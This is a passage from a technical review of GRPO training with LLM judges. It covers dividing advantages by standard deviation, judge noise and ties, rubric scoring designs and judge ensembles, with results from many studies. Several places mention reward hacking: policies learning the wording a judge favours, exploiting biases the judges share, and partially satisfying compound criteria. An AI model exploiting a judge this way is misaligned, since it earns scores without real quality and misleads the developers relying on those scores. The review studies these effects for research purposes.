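Without the division, GRPO optimises the average success rate. Dividing changes the objective to the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. On the arcsine scale, a rise in success rate from 5% to 10% adds 0.19, while a rise from 50% to 55% adds only 0.10. Both objectives reach their maximum when the policy solves every prompt, but the choice between them affects which prompts improve first and which are sacrificed if the policy can't solve them all.

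Dividing by the standard deviation can shift substantial weight to very easy and very hard prompts. For very large groups on the Big-Math problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that prompts with a success rate below 10% or above 90% account for 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. At $G = 8$, many of the groups for these prompts have identical rewards and contribute nothing to the update, and in a simulation the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

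In the same simulation, the hardest quarter of the prompts reached a success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Some of that gap may come from larger steps, because $\sigma$ never exceeds 0.5 and dividing by it therefore at least doubles every update at a given learning rate. Each simulated prompt also had its own parameter, so progress on hard prompts could not reduce success on the others.

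### Whether dividing breaks convergence

In *SeeUPO*, a method for training agents over several turns, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) object that dividing by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma$, removes the guarantee that no update lowers the average reward. The guarantee comes from a framework called mirror learning and requires that a certain penalty for changing the policy is never negative. Clipped updates with mean-subtracted advantages meet this condition on single-turn tasks. With division by $\sigma$, the proof needs $\sigma \geq 1$ for responses with positive advantages and $\sigma \leq 1$ for those with negative ones, so it holds only if $\sigma$ is exactly 1 on every prompt. Hu and colleagues find that dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch is harmless, because multiplying the entire objective by a constant doesn't change which policy maximises it.

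This shows that one proof fails, which doesn't mean that training fails. If the policy could change its behaviour on each prompt independently, the argument that batch scaling is harmless would also apply to group scaling, since multiplying one prompt's objective by a positive factor doesn't move that objective's maximum. But prompts share weights, so an update can raise one prompt's success rate from 5% to 10% while lowering another's from 50% to 42%. This increases the arcsine objective but reduces the average success rate. The guarantee is therefore lost because of the same difficulty bias, and the loss matters to the extent that improving on some prompts worsens performance on others.

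Their own experiment does not support dropping the scaling altogether. With Qwen3-14B on two tool-use benchmarks, the average success rate was 47.1% with no scaling, 60.3% with group scaling and 60.8% with batch scaling. Most of the difference came from one benchmark, AppWorld. One possible reason for the lower rate without scaling is that unscaled advantages are smaller, so the fixed penalty on drift from the reference model has a larger relative effect.

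### The case for dividing

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, interpret the division as adapting the step size to each prompt. An update follows the slope of the objective at the current weights, and how far it can safely go depends on how quickly that slope changes. When the policy almost always passes or almost always fails a prompt, the success rate is on a flat end of an S-shaped curve, and a longer step is safe.

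In their model, the curvature of a prompt's expected reward is at most $4X^2p(1-p)$, where $X$ bounds the size of the features that describe the prompt and its possible answers. A step moves the policy to a point where the curvature may be higher, and the bound that holds along the whole step is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is $\sigma$. This suggests dividing by $\sigma$ rather than by $p(1-p)$.

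The convergence result concerns $\nabla J_i$, the gradient of the expected reward on prompt $i$. With $n$ prompts, $T$ steps and an initial success rate $p_0$, the smallest expected value of $\|\nabla J_i\|^2$ during training is at most

$$\frac{2n(1-p_0)X^2}{T} \ \text{ without division,} \qquad \frac{2n(1-p_0)X^2}{T}\cdot\frac{5}{2}\,\bar\sigma_i \ \text{ with division,}$$

where $\bar\sigma_i$ is the prompt's average standard deviation over the run. On average, dividing gives the better bound when the standard deviation across prompts and steps averages less than 0.4. This holds, for instance, if every success rate is below 20% or above 80%. If every success rate were 50%, dividing would make the bound 25% worse. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the average ended at about 0.19, well inside the favourable range.

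A smaller upper bound suggests faster training but doesn't prove it, and a vanishing gradient doesn't necessarily mean the policy is the best available. The proof also assumes right-or-wrong rewards, a single correct answer per prompt, exact gradients, and a log-linear policy, which is far simpler than a neural network.

The most important assumption here is that different prompts have orthogonal features, so training on one doesn't affect the others. Giving hard prompts extra weight therefore can't worsen results on the others, and the model rules out the harm that worries Liu and colleagues. Ge and colleagues found that the gradients of different GSM8K prompts were nearly orthogonal at the start of training and became increasingly coupled later.

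The experiments support dividing by the group's standard deviation under some conditions. With a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model on GSM8K, all methods did equally well for the first 100 steps. By step 300, the division was ahead of plain mean subtraction by about 3 points of training accuracy on easier prompts and 7 on harder ones. The gap then narrowed. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the harder levels of MATH showed the same ordering on held-out competition problems. The division brought no benefit when the training set covered all levels of MATH and the model could already solve most of it. Group scaling, batch scaling and no scaling ended within one standard deviation of each other over three runs. Ge and colleagues attribute this to the few unsolved prompts being similar, which left little variation for an adaptive step size to adjust to.

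Other comparisons are less informative because they test Dr. GRPO, which removes the length averaging as well. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports 52.9% and 54.4% for Dr. GRPO in two runs of a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, against 52.6% for GRPO, after only 80 steps. In *RAGEN-2*, a study of training on games and reasoning tasks, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) recorded a four-task average of 67.5% for GRPO and 55.8% for Dr. GRPO. Nearly all of that difference came from FrozenLake, a navigation game on slippery ice, where GRPO scored 70.9% and Dr. GRPO scored 23.2%. On the other three tasks, the two methods were within a point of each other.

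### Why graded scores raise the stakes

With right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$ has a fairly mild effect. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* that at $G = 8$ it stays within a factor of 1.51 of dividing by a constant, because $\sigma$ ranges only from 0.331 to 0.5 in a group with both right and wrong answers. When a judge gives graded scores, $\sigma$ has no such lower bound.

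| Scores | $\sigma$ | Score minus mean | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.81, 0.81, 0.82 | 0.007 | −0.01, 0, 0, +0.01 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.354 | −0.5, 0, 0, +0.5 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |

The differences in the second group are fifty times as large, yet the advantages are identical.

That can be useful. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason for dividing, that it makes advantages comparable across prompts with different reward ranges. A judge might score one prompt's responses between 0.80 and 0.82 and use the full scale on another, even though the distinctions it draws are equally real on both. But if the first four responses really are about equally good, dividing turns a trivial difference into a full-strength update, and we can't tell from the scores alone which case we have.

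Part of the curvature argument carries over to graded scores. In a log-linear model, the curvature is at most proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards, whatever their scale, so a long step on the first group is safe. But the slope also shrinks with the spread of the scores, so if the two prompts are otherwise alike, the first group's step should improve the expected score by only about a fiftieth as much as the second's. Pursuing this small gain has no downside when the gradients are exact, but it does when the judge makes errors.

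Wang and colleagues work out that price. They treat each reward as the response's true average score plus a random error with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, much as *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) does for LLM judges. With the division, the mean squared error of a group's gradient satisfies

$$\text{error} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma^2}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|v\|^2$$

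where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the policy's rewards on that prompt. Dividing the rewards by $\sigma$ divides their errors by it too, so for a fixed amount of judge error, halving $\sigma$ quadruples the minimum noise.

The growth is bounded because $\sigma^2$ includes the variance of the errors and so can't fall below $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The ratio is the share of the reward variance that is error. Suppose the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. If true quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.35, errors make up 2% of the variance. If it varies by 0.05, they make up half, and if it varies by 0.007, as in the first group, they make up 98%. After the division, all three groups have advantages of the same typical size, even though the last group's are almost pure noise. Without the division, its update would be far smaller.

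*RAGEN-2* used rewards from games and answer checks, so it did not test this with a judge. Two other experiments with graded rewards support different conclusions. Li and colleagues trained models to recommend films in reply to Reddit requests. In one version, the reward for a title was the share of people in the thread who suggested it. A title that one person in 40 named could then receive the same advantage as a title that all 40 named. One run diverged after about 850 steps. However, another model trained normally on the same reward with a control on response length, and group scaling did better than batch scaling. Li and colleagues therefore regard the amplification as a worst case.

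*AlphaBet* (2026) found clearer harm in forecasting. The policy stated probabilities for future events and received a Brier or log score, both of which are best on average when the stated probability equals the true one. Dividing by $\sigma$ made the policy overconfident and both scores steadily worse, while the share of correct top choices stayed about the same.

The Brier score shows how this can happen. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70% and the responses in a group state probabilities close to some value $q$. If the event happens, stating a slightly higher probability gains an amount proportional to $1-q$. If it doesn't, the loss is proportional to $q$. On average, the gain and loss balance at $q = 0.7$. But the spread of scores within the group is also proportional to $1-q$ if the event happens and $q$ if it doesn't, so dividing by the spread cancels these factors. The update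 then pushes the stated probability up in 70% of cases and down in 30%, equally strongly each time, and the policy drifts towards certainty. The division therefore changes which answer is best on a single prompt, as well as reweighting prompts. A judge could cause a similar distortion if something random that affects a whole group, such as which reference answer the judge sees, also affected the spread of its scores.

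### Options in between

The simplest compromise is to set a minimum for the denominator. *Or Else* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) divides by $\max(\sigma, \delta)$ when training on reward-model scores. With $\delta = 0.05$, the nearly tied group in the table would have advantages of −0.2, 0, 0 and +0.2, and the other group would keep its ±1.41. Trainers often add a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero, but the 0.0001 that Li and colleagues add would reduce the nearly tied group's 1.41 only to 1.39. A natural choice for $\delta$ is the standard deviation of the judge's scores when it marks the same response repeatedly. The experiments in *Or Else* concern a replacement for clipping, so they don't show how much the minimum helps.

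Batch-wide scaling divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, which preserves their relative sizes. In a batch containing only the two groups in the table, the nearly tied group would have advantages of ±0.04 and the other ±2. Batch-wide scaling therefore protects against amplified noise, but it does not correct for prompts on which the judge uses a narrow range of scores. The choice seems to matter little for right-or-wrong rewards. Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of scaling in ten combinations of model and dataset. Group scaling was ahead in six, by 0.1 to 1.2 points of recall, and batch scaling was ahead in the other four, by at most 0.35 points.

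Another approach is to discard groups with low reward variance, even when it is not zero. Wang and colleagues rank the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keep the top ones that together make up a set share of the total, such as 90%. This raised GRPO's average over the four tasks from 67.5% to 71.2%, although the FrozenLake score fell by 3 points. High variance is useful only when it reflects real differences between responses. In a separate test on FrozenLake, the benefit of filtering disappeared when the game was at least 80% random. By the same logic, a judge that scores some prompts erratically would make those prompts look the most informative.

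Ge and colleagues propose IS-GRPO, which keeps the division but selects prompts with probability proportional to $\sigma$. The two factors cancel, so the average update follows the plain average reward again, while each selected prompt still gets its adapted step. The convergence proof doesn't need the assumption that training on one prompt leaves the others unaffected. IS-GRPO had a small lead on the mostly solved MATH set, where the three kinds of scaling tied. The trainer has to keep a running estimate of $\sigma$ for every prompt, which is practical only if training returns to the same prompts many times.

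Open training reports differ on this choice. DAPO, an open-source system from 2025, keeps the division and discards silent groups, according to Bay and Yearick. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 Mistral AI report for batch-wide scaling. Liu and colleagues' recipe omits the division and reached 43.3% on the AIME 2024 competition problems with a 7-billion-parameter model. We can't rank the options from these results because the systems differ in too many other ways.

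A decisive experiment for judge rewards would train the same starting policy, with the same judge and rubrics, under each of four rules: no division, group scaling, batch scaling, and a minimum denominator. Each rule would need its own tuned learning rate, because the division changes the step size, and all four would have to treat response length the same way. Before training, the judge would score a sample of responses several times. Among prompts with closely spaced scores, this would show where the judge ranks the responses consistently and where the ranking is mostly error.

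A reference judge that is stronger than the training judge and never used for training would then score the trained policies on both kinds of prompt. If the division recovers real distinctions that the judge scores within a narrow range, group scaling should beat batch scaling on the first kind. If it mainly amplifies errors, group scaling should do worse on the second kind, and a minimum denominator set to the size of the judge's error should do at least as well overall.

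## When the judge's scores are noisy, tied or nearly constant

A judge's errors enter the advantages whether or not the trainer divides by the group's standard deviation. The damage depends on how large the errors are relative to the real differences between responses. A judge can also give nearly every response the same score, which leaves GRPO with few differences to learn from. Using a coarser scale to hide small errors can make this problem worse because it creates more ties.

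### What random errors do to an advantage

Suppose response $i$ has true quality $Q_i$ and the judge's score is off by a random error $\varepsilon_i$, which averages zero and has standard deviation $\sigma_\varepsilon$. The reward is $R_i = Q_i + \varepsilon_i$, and subtracting the group mean leaves

$$R_i - \mu = (Q_i - \bar Q) + (\varepsilon_i - \bar\varepsilon)$$

where the bars stand for group averages. An error common to the whole group cancels, so a judge that marks every response to a prompt half a point too high does no harm. The second bracket is the error that remains. If the errors are independent, its variance is $\sigma_\varepsilon^2(1 - 1/G)$.

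The advantage has the wrong sign when this remaining error outweighs the true gap and points the other way. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* defines a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the variance of true quality within the group divided by $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. With normally distributed errors, a response whose true quality lies one standard deviation from the group mean gets the right sign with probability

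$$P_{\text{right}} = \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{G}{G-1}\cdot \text{SNR}}\,\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The table works this out for $G = 8$ and true quality with a standard deviation of 0.10. The last two columns extend the calculation to a response much closer to the mean and to the average response, assuming that true quality is also normally distributed.

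| Judge's error | SNR | One SD from the mean | A quarter of an SD from the mean | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 98% | 70% | 85% |
| 0.10 | 1 | 86% | 61% | 75% |

The formula therefore makes the judge look more reliable than it is, because most responses lie within one standard deviation of the mean. The paper also calls its figures a best case because errors on responses to the same prompt are correlated. In the simplest case, where every pair of errors has the same positive correlation, this correlation helps, because the shared part of the errors cancels when the group mean is subtracted. Correlation is harmful when the errors depend on something that varies within the group, such as response length.

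If the judge's errors average zero for every response, they can give individual advantages the wrong sign and slow training down. They don't change the average gradient, as long as advantages aren't divided by the group's standard deviation. Errors that consistently favour some kinds of response do change the gradient's direction, and taking more samples doesn't remove that bias.

### How inconsistent judges are

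Measuring $\sigma_\varepsilon$ requires responses that deserve the same score. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* started with 60 travel plans, each for a party of two, three, five or eight people with conflicting wishes. It produced 55 variants of each plan by reordering sections, paraphrasing or changing the format, while keeping the itinerary and the facts the same. It also submitted each original five times unchanged. Three judges (Qwen3.5-Plus, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) scored everything from 1 to 10, with the randomness in their output turned off.

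For medium- and high-quality plans for eight people, the variance was 0.42 between identical submissions (a standard deviation of 0.65 points) and 1.10 between variants (1.05 points). If the plans in a group truly differed by about one point, the SNR would be close to 1. In one case, changing only the order in which a plan discussed its three travellers moved Gemini's score from 3.5 to 5.5, and DeepSeek's scores for five orderings ranged from 3.5 to 8.3.

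Gemini gave identical submissions identical scores every time, so repeated scoring alone would not have revealed its sensitivity to wording. For medium-quality plans for five people, the variance of its scores between variants was 1.72, tied with DeepSeek's variance for high-quality plans as the highest for that group size. This measurement assumes that all the variants deserve the same score, so it overstates the error if some were clearer than others. The error from wording is also only partly random during training, because the policy generates its own wording and can learn which wording the judge scores higher.

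The scores for low-quality plans for eight people had a variance of only 0.25 between variants, probably because they clustered around 3, near the bottom of the scale, and had little room to vary. Consistency alone is therefore a poor test of a judge, because a judge that always gave the same score would be perfectly consistent.

### Ties and saturation

Coarse scales produce ties through rounding. If four responses deserve 3.6, 3.9, 4.1 and 4.4 on a five-point scale, a judge that rounds correctly gives each of them 4, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no reward signal. Rounding can also exaggerate a difference, since 4.4 and 4.6 become 4 and 5.

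A finer scale doesn't help if the judge gives nearly every response the top score. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to write reasoning that a second, frozen model turned into a program or an answer. Half of the reward depended on whether the result passed its tests. The other half was a quality score for the reasoning, multiplied by how much the reasoning raised the frozen model's success rate. In one version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used a rubric to give the quality score, from 0 to 10 with decimals allowed. Of 600 scores logged during training, 573 were the maximum. At that rate, all eight scores would be the maximum in at least 69% of groups of eight.

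A constant score contributes nothing to the ranking, even inside a more complicated reward. Let $p_i$ be the frozen model's success rate with reasoning $i$, $p_0$ its success rate with no reasoning, and $c$ the quality score that every response in the group receives. The expected reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}p_i + \tfrac{1}{2}c\,(p_i - p_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+c)\,p_i - \tfrac{1}{2}c\,p_0$$

The last term is the same for the whole group, so subtracting the mean removes it. The factor $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+c)$ multiplies every response's reward equally, so dividing by the standard deviation removes that too. Only the ranking by $p_i$ remains, so the judge has no effect.

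The results fit this lemma. On four coding benchmarks, the policy averaged 51.5% with the saturated judge and 52.3% with test results alone. It averaged 54.9% when the quality score came from a reward model that Han and colleagues had trained to tell sound reasoning from copies with planted errors. On held-out maths problems, this model scored the sound version above the flawed one in 99% of pairs, with averages of 0.93 for sound versions and 0.27 for flawed ones. This test was easy because the planted errors came from the same process as the model's training data. The saturated judge was also a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might well have spread its scores more widely.

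### Designing rewards that vary

Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, start from the same problem. They set four requirements for a GRPO reward:

- It varies within a group whenever the responses differ in quality.
- It rises as a response does better on the rubric.
- It keeps partial credit.
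- It takes account of how many criteria the rubric has, since long rubrics are usually harder to satisfy.

They trained Qwen3-14B on heart-related questions with six responses per prompt, and left out prompts with fewer than four criteria because such prompts tend to give trivial rewards. GPT-OSS-120B judged each criterion separately. On 500 heart-related HealthBench prompts, the model's accuracy was 36.2% before GRPO. It rose to 39.6% with Gunjal and colleagues' weighted share of criteria met, and to 41.2% with their single overall rating. With the two new rewards, it rose to 49.8% and 50.2%, close to the judge's own 50.8%.

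The gain is large and statistically significant across the test prompts, but the four requirements don't fully explain it. The weighted share of criteria met already gives partial credit, rises with each criterion met, and varies whenever responses earn different weights, so it lacks only the adjustment for rubric length. The better of the new rewards includes a bonus that grows with the logarithm of the number of criteria, which Ahmadi and colleagues credit with producing larger updates on long rubrics. However, all responses to a prompt are scored on the same rubric, and normalisation would remove a bonus that added the same amount to all their rewards or multiplied them all by the same factor. The bonus can help only by changing the relative gaps between responses to the same prompt, for example by widening those near the top.

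Variance alone is also not enough, because a judge that scored at random would produce it too. A practising clinician reviewed 56 answers from the best policy and found 61% clinically acceptable. The clinician rated one answer unsafe, but judged that eight could cause serious or life-threatening harm if someone acted on them without further clinical input. The review covered only this policy, so it evaluates the final model but not the reward design.

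### Better scores from one judge

A trainer can also keep the reward formula and improve the scores that go into it. Methods for doing this differ in how many judge calls they need and which errors they can reduce.

| Remedy | Calls for 8 responses | What it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score from token probabilities | 8 | Rounding and ties | Sensitivity to wording, consistent bias |
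| $M$ calls per response, averaged | $8M$ | Variation between identical calls | Sensitivity to wording, consistent bias |
| Two different judges | 16 | Errors the judges don't share | Errors they share |
| Comparing every pair | 28, or 56 in both orders | Ties between similar responses | Biases that affect comparisons |

The remedy that takes the least extra compute is to use the judge's expected rating instead of its most likely one. Before a judge writes a rating from 1 to 5, it assigns a probability to each digit. If one response gets 0.9 for a 4 and 0.1 for a 5, and another gets 0.55 and 0.45, the most likely rating is 4 for both. The expected ratings are 4.1 and 4.45, which breaks the tie without another call to the judge.

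This works only if the judge's provider returns the probabilities. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's interface for Gemini did not, and that DeepSeek-V3.1 stopped returning them during the project. The rating also has to fit in a single token, which rules out a simple 10-point scale. The judges in these experiments wrote only the rating. If a judge reasons first, the probabilities depend on the reasoning it wrote, so they capture less of its uncertainty.

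Repeated calls are more expensive. Averaging $M$ independent calls divides the random variance by $M$, so four calls raise the SNR from 1 to 4 and the chance of a correct sign from 86% to 98% in the earlier example. Whether this is worth it depends on what else the money could buy. Suppose that generating a response costs $a$ times as much as judging it once. For a fixed budget, with undivided advantages and independent errors, the noise from sampling and judging is smallest at about

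$$M^* = \sqrt{\frac{a}{\text{SNR}}}$$

calls per response. At an SNR of 1, two calls are best if a response costs four times as much as a judgment. If the two cost the same, one call is best and the rest of the budget should go on new responses. Extra calls therefore make sense when judging is cheap and very noisy.

Averaging repeated calls also leaves much of the error. In the travel-plan experiment, variation between identical submissions could account for only about 0.42 of the 1.10 variance. Even unlimited calls would leave a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, and repeating Gemini's calls would not reduce the error. As $M$ grows, the average converges to the judge's expected score, which may differ from the score the designer intended.

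### Combining two judges

Different judges may make different errors, and averaging then cancels some of them. If $K$ judges have equally large errors and any two judges' errors have correlation $r$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma_\varepsilon^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{K}\right)$$

The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but the first does not. With an SNR of 1 for each judge and $r = 0.5$, a second judge raises the chance of a correct sign from 86% to 89%, and no number of judges can raise it above 93%. If all the judges overrate confident-sounding answers to the same degree, averaging their scores leaves that bias unchanged, and the policy can learn to exploit it.

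Liu and colleagues tested ensembles during training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on the medical and scientific prompts of Gunjal and colleagues, using eight responses per prompt and 6,400 per run. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. With the rubrics unchanged, the HealthBench score ranged from 29.6% to 33.9% depending on which of five judges was used.

Their method, Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles (RaRE), adds two steps to a plain average. The first gives more weight to a judge whose rating probabilities are concentrated. If judge $j$ has expected rating $E_j$ and its distribution over ratings has variance $V_j$, the combined reward is

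$$R = \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{\sum_j c_j E_j}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{1 + V_j}$$

A judge that is certain of a 4 has a weight of 1. A second judge, split evenly between 2 and 4, has an expected rating of 3, a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. The weighted average of the two ratings is 3.67, compared with an unweighted average of 3.5.

The second step drops responses on which the judges disagree. When their ratings of a response differ by more than a set fraction of the scale, RaRE replaces that response's reward with the mean reward of the responses it keeps, so its advantage is zero. The best threshold for medicine was 0.30, or 1.2 points on a five-point scale.

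| Judges used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 25.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 30.7% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average with dropping | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weighting | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, whole-number ratings with dropping | 29.5% |
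| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weighting with dropping | 36.4% |

Averaging the two judges' scores did worse than using the better judge alone, so adding a second judge does not always help. The full method, RaRE, did better than any judge used alone. GPT-4o-mini was the judge for both the evaluation and some of the training runs, so Liu and colleagues regraded the answers with GLM-5.3-Flash. RaRE stayed first with 35.5%, while the policy trained on GPT-4o-mini alone fell from 33.9% to 30.8%. RaRE's judge calls cost \$4.46 per run. Using GPT-4o as the only judge cost \$18.42 and produced a policy that scored 33.5%. Querying two judges in turn doubled the wait for rewards, from about one second per batch to two.

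On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with known answers, RaRE scored 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%. This difference was not statistically significant over five training runs.

The medical result is less certain than its confidence interval of 35.3% to 37.4% suggests, because the interval covers variation between test prompts but not between training runs. Small changes to the method had implausibly large effects. With Gemini and DeepSeek, on a subset of 1,000 prompts, dropping no responses gave 31.4%, dropping 2% gave 27.3% and dropping 5% gave 33.0%. Replacing $c_j$ with the probability of the judge's most likely rating cut the score from 33.6% to 21.4%, below the untrained policy, even though both formulas give a weight of 1 to a judge that puts all its probability on one rating and 0.5 to a judge split evenly between 2 and 4. These swings seem more likely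 to come from unstable training than from the reward, but repeated runs would be needed to confirm this.

RaRE's reason for dropping responses is also questionable. In four further runs with GPT-4o-mini and the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as judges, RaRE dropped about a quarter of the responses. GPT-4o-mini had rated 99.6% of these higher than DeepSeek had, so most of the disagreement came from GPT-4o-mini being more lenient. If that leniency were the same for every response, subtracting the group mean would remove it without dropping any responses.

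Some dropped responses carried useful information. One answer argued for overriding a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, although an essential criterion required the opposite. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 and DeepSeek 1.96. Dropping it kept a misleading reward out of training but also discarded DeepSeek's correct low score. A simple improvement to test is to subtract each judge's group mean before measuring disagreement. The trainer would then drop a response only when the judges disagreed about how it compared with the rest of the group.

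### Comparing responses with each other

GRPO uses only differences within a group, so a judge could compare the responses directly instead of scoring each one. Let $s(y_i, y_j)$ measure how strongly the judge prefers response $i$ to response $j$, with $s(y_j, y_i) = -s(y_i, y_j)$. The average over the rest of the group,

$$\hat s_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(y_i, y_j)$$

can then serve as the reward. If each comparison is just the difference between two separate scores, $R_i - R_j$, this average equals $R_i - b_i$, the reward minus the leave-one-out baseline, and the method is ordinary GRPO again. Comparisons help only if they contain something that separate scores miss, as when a judge would give two responses a 4 each but can see which is better.

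*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) avoids having to judge every pair separately. A model trained on human preferences reads each response once and turns it into a short list of numbers. Simple arithmetic on two of these lists gives the preference between the responses along several dimensions of quality. The method normalises each dimension within the group and adds the results, with weights that depend on the prompt. It can also represent cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the group contains only those three responses and the preferences are equally strong, each response's average preference is zero and the group provides no training signal.

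With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the policy, the method had a length-adjusted win rate of 56.5% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with an ordinary reward model trained on the same preference data. The same method with only one dimension had a win rate of 44.2%, so most of the gain came from using several dimensions, and at most a small part came from comparison alone.

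Prompted judges gave mixed results when Liu and colleagues had them choose the better of two responses instead of rating each separately. On the subset of 1,000 prompts, the trained policy's score rose from 29.6% to 31.2% with GPT-4o-mini, but fell from 31.7% to 30.6% with DeepSeek and from 31.0% to 17.2% with Gemini. The judges had to pick a winner even when the responses were about equally good, and a forced choice like this turns negligible differences into rewards.

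A fair test of pairwise comparison against separate ratings would use the same judge and the same number of calls for both. Comparing every pair in a group of eight responses takes 28 calls, enough to rate each response separately three or four times. A gain should be attributed to comparison only if it remains when separate ratings get that many calls and use expected scores where the judge's probabilities are available.

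## One overall judgment or a score for each criterion

The size of a judge's errors depends partly on the question it is asked. "Does it recommend about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate?" leaves far less to the judge's discretion than "How good is this response?" Three scoring designs are common. In an overall judgment without a rubric, the judge reads the prompt and response and returns one rating, say from 1 to 10. In implicit aggregation, it also reads the whole rubric but still returns one rating. In explicit aggregation, it gives a separate verdict on each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts. The terms "implicit" and "explicit" come from Gunjal and colleagues, who trained policies with all three designs.

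### The weighted sum with negative criteria

The weighted share of criteria met assumes that every criterion describes something good. Many rubrics also list errors and give them negative weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula for these:

$$R(x,y) = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_{k} w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}\right)$$

Here $s_k$ is 1 if the response has the feature that criterion $k$ describes, whether good or bad. The denominator sums only the positive weights, so a response with every listed merit and no listed error scores 1. The clip function raises any negative result to 0. *CLR-voyance* (2026), which trains models to support decisions about hospital patients, uses the same formula.

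It also works with graded scores. In an example from *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), criteria with weights of 10 and 5 receive scores of 4 and 2, for a weighted total of 50 units. An error with a weight of −10 and a score of 3 subtracts 30. That leaves 20 of a possible 60 units, or 33.3%.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead treats each error as something to avoid, and gives credit for avoiding it. If $P$ is the total positive weight and $N$ the total size of the negative weights, this reward equals $(PR + N)/(P+N)$, where $R$ is the signed reward before clipping. The two versions therefore rank responses identically and give the same advantages after division by the group's standard deviation. Clipping breaks the equivalence, as a rubric with weights of +5, +3 and −4 shows:

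| Response | Signed total | Signed and clipped | Credit for avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both merits, no error | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both merits, error | 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| No merits, no error | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Smaller merit, error | −1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| No merits, error | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The last three responses tie after clipping, so a group made up only of such responses provides no learning signal. These groups are most likely early in training, when the policy makes many errors.

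### The case for each design

One of Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics concerns a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The usual calculation gives a bicarbonate requirement of 780 mEq, but correcting the acidity too quickly is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours. The positive criteria have a total weight of 22, including 5 for the calculation, 5 for the safe dose, 4 for explaining the partial correction, 3 for showing the steps and 3 for using the patient's data. A response loses 1 for giving the full amount without mentioning the risk.

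A response that does all the arithmetic but recommends the full 780 mEq can earn 10 points, or 0.45. One that recommends 150 mEq and explains why but shows no calculation earns 9 points, or 0.41. A judge that gives an overall rating can take into account that a dangerous recommendation makes the correct arithmetic nearly worthless, even if no one has set a weight for that combination.

Doing without a rubric also saves the work of writing one for each prompt, and it lets the judge penalise faults that a rubric writer would not have foreseen. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, argue for separate scores but accept that rubrics suit some tasks badly, such as those where quality has to be judged as a whole. Implicit aggregation is a compromise in which the judge is given the criteria for the prompt but decides how to weigh them.

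The main argument for explicit aggregation is that people can inspect the result. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Voices, One Reward* that every part of the reward belongs to a named criterion. If training goes wrong, a developer can see which criteria the policy has learned to satisfy and compare the judge's verdicts on them with an expert's. A single overall rating doesn't show which criteria a response met. Separate scores also give partial credit to a response that meets only some of the criteria.

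Fixed weights are especially useful in GRPO because they apply the same priorities to every response in a group. A judge that gives overall ratings may emphasise accuracy in one response and completeness in the next, which adds noise to the comparison within the group. However, *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that equally weighted criteria can still have unequal influence.

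A rubric writer can also address the bicarbonate problem with a single criterion that requires both the calculation and the safe dose. Such compound criteria need a careful judge, because *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* lists partial satisfaction of them among the recurring ways that policies exploit weak judges.

### The original comparison

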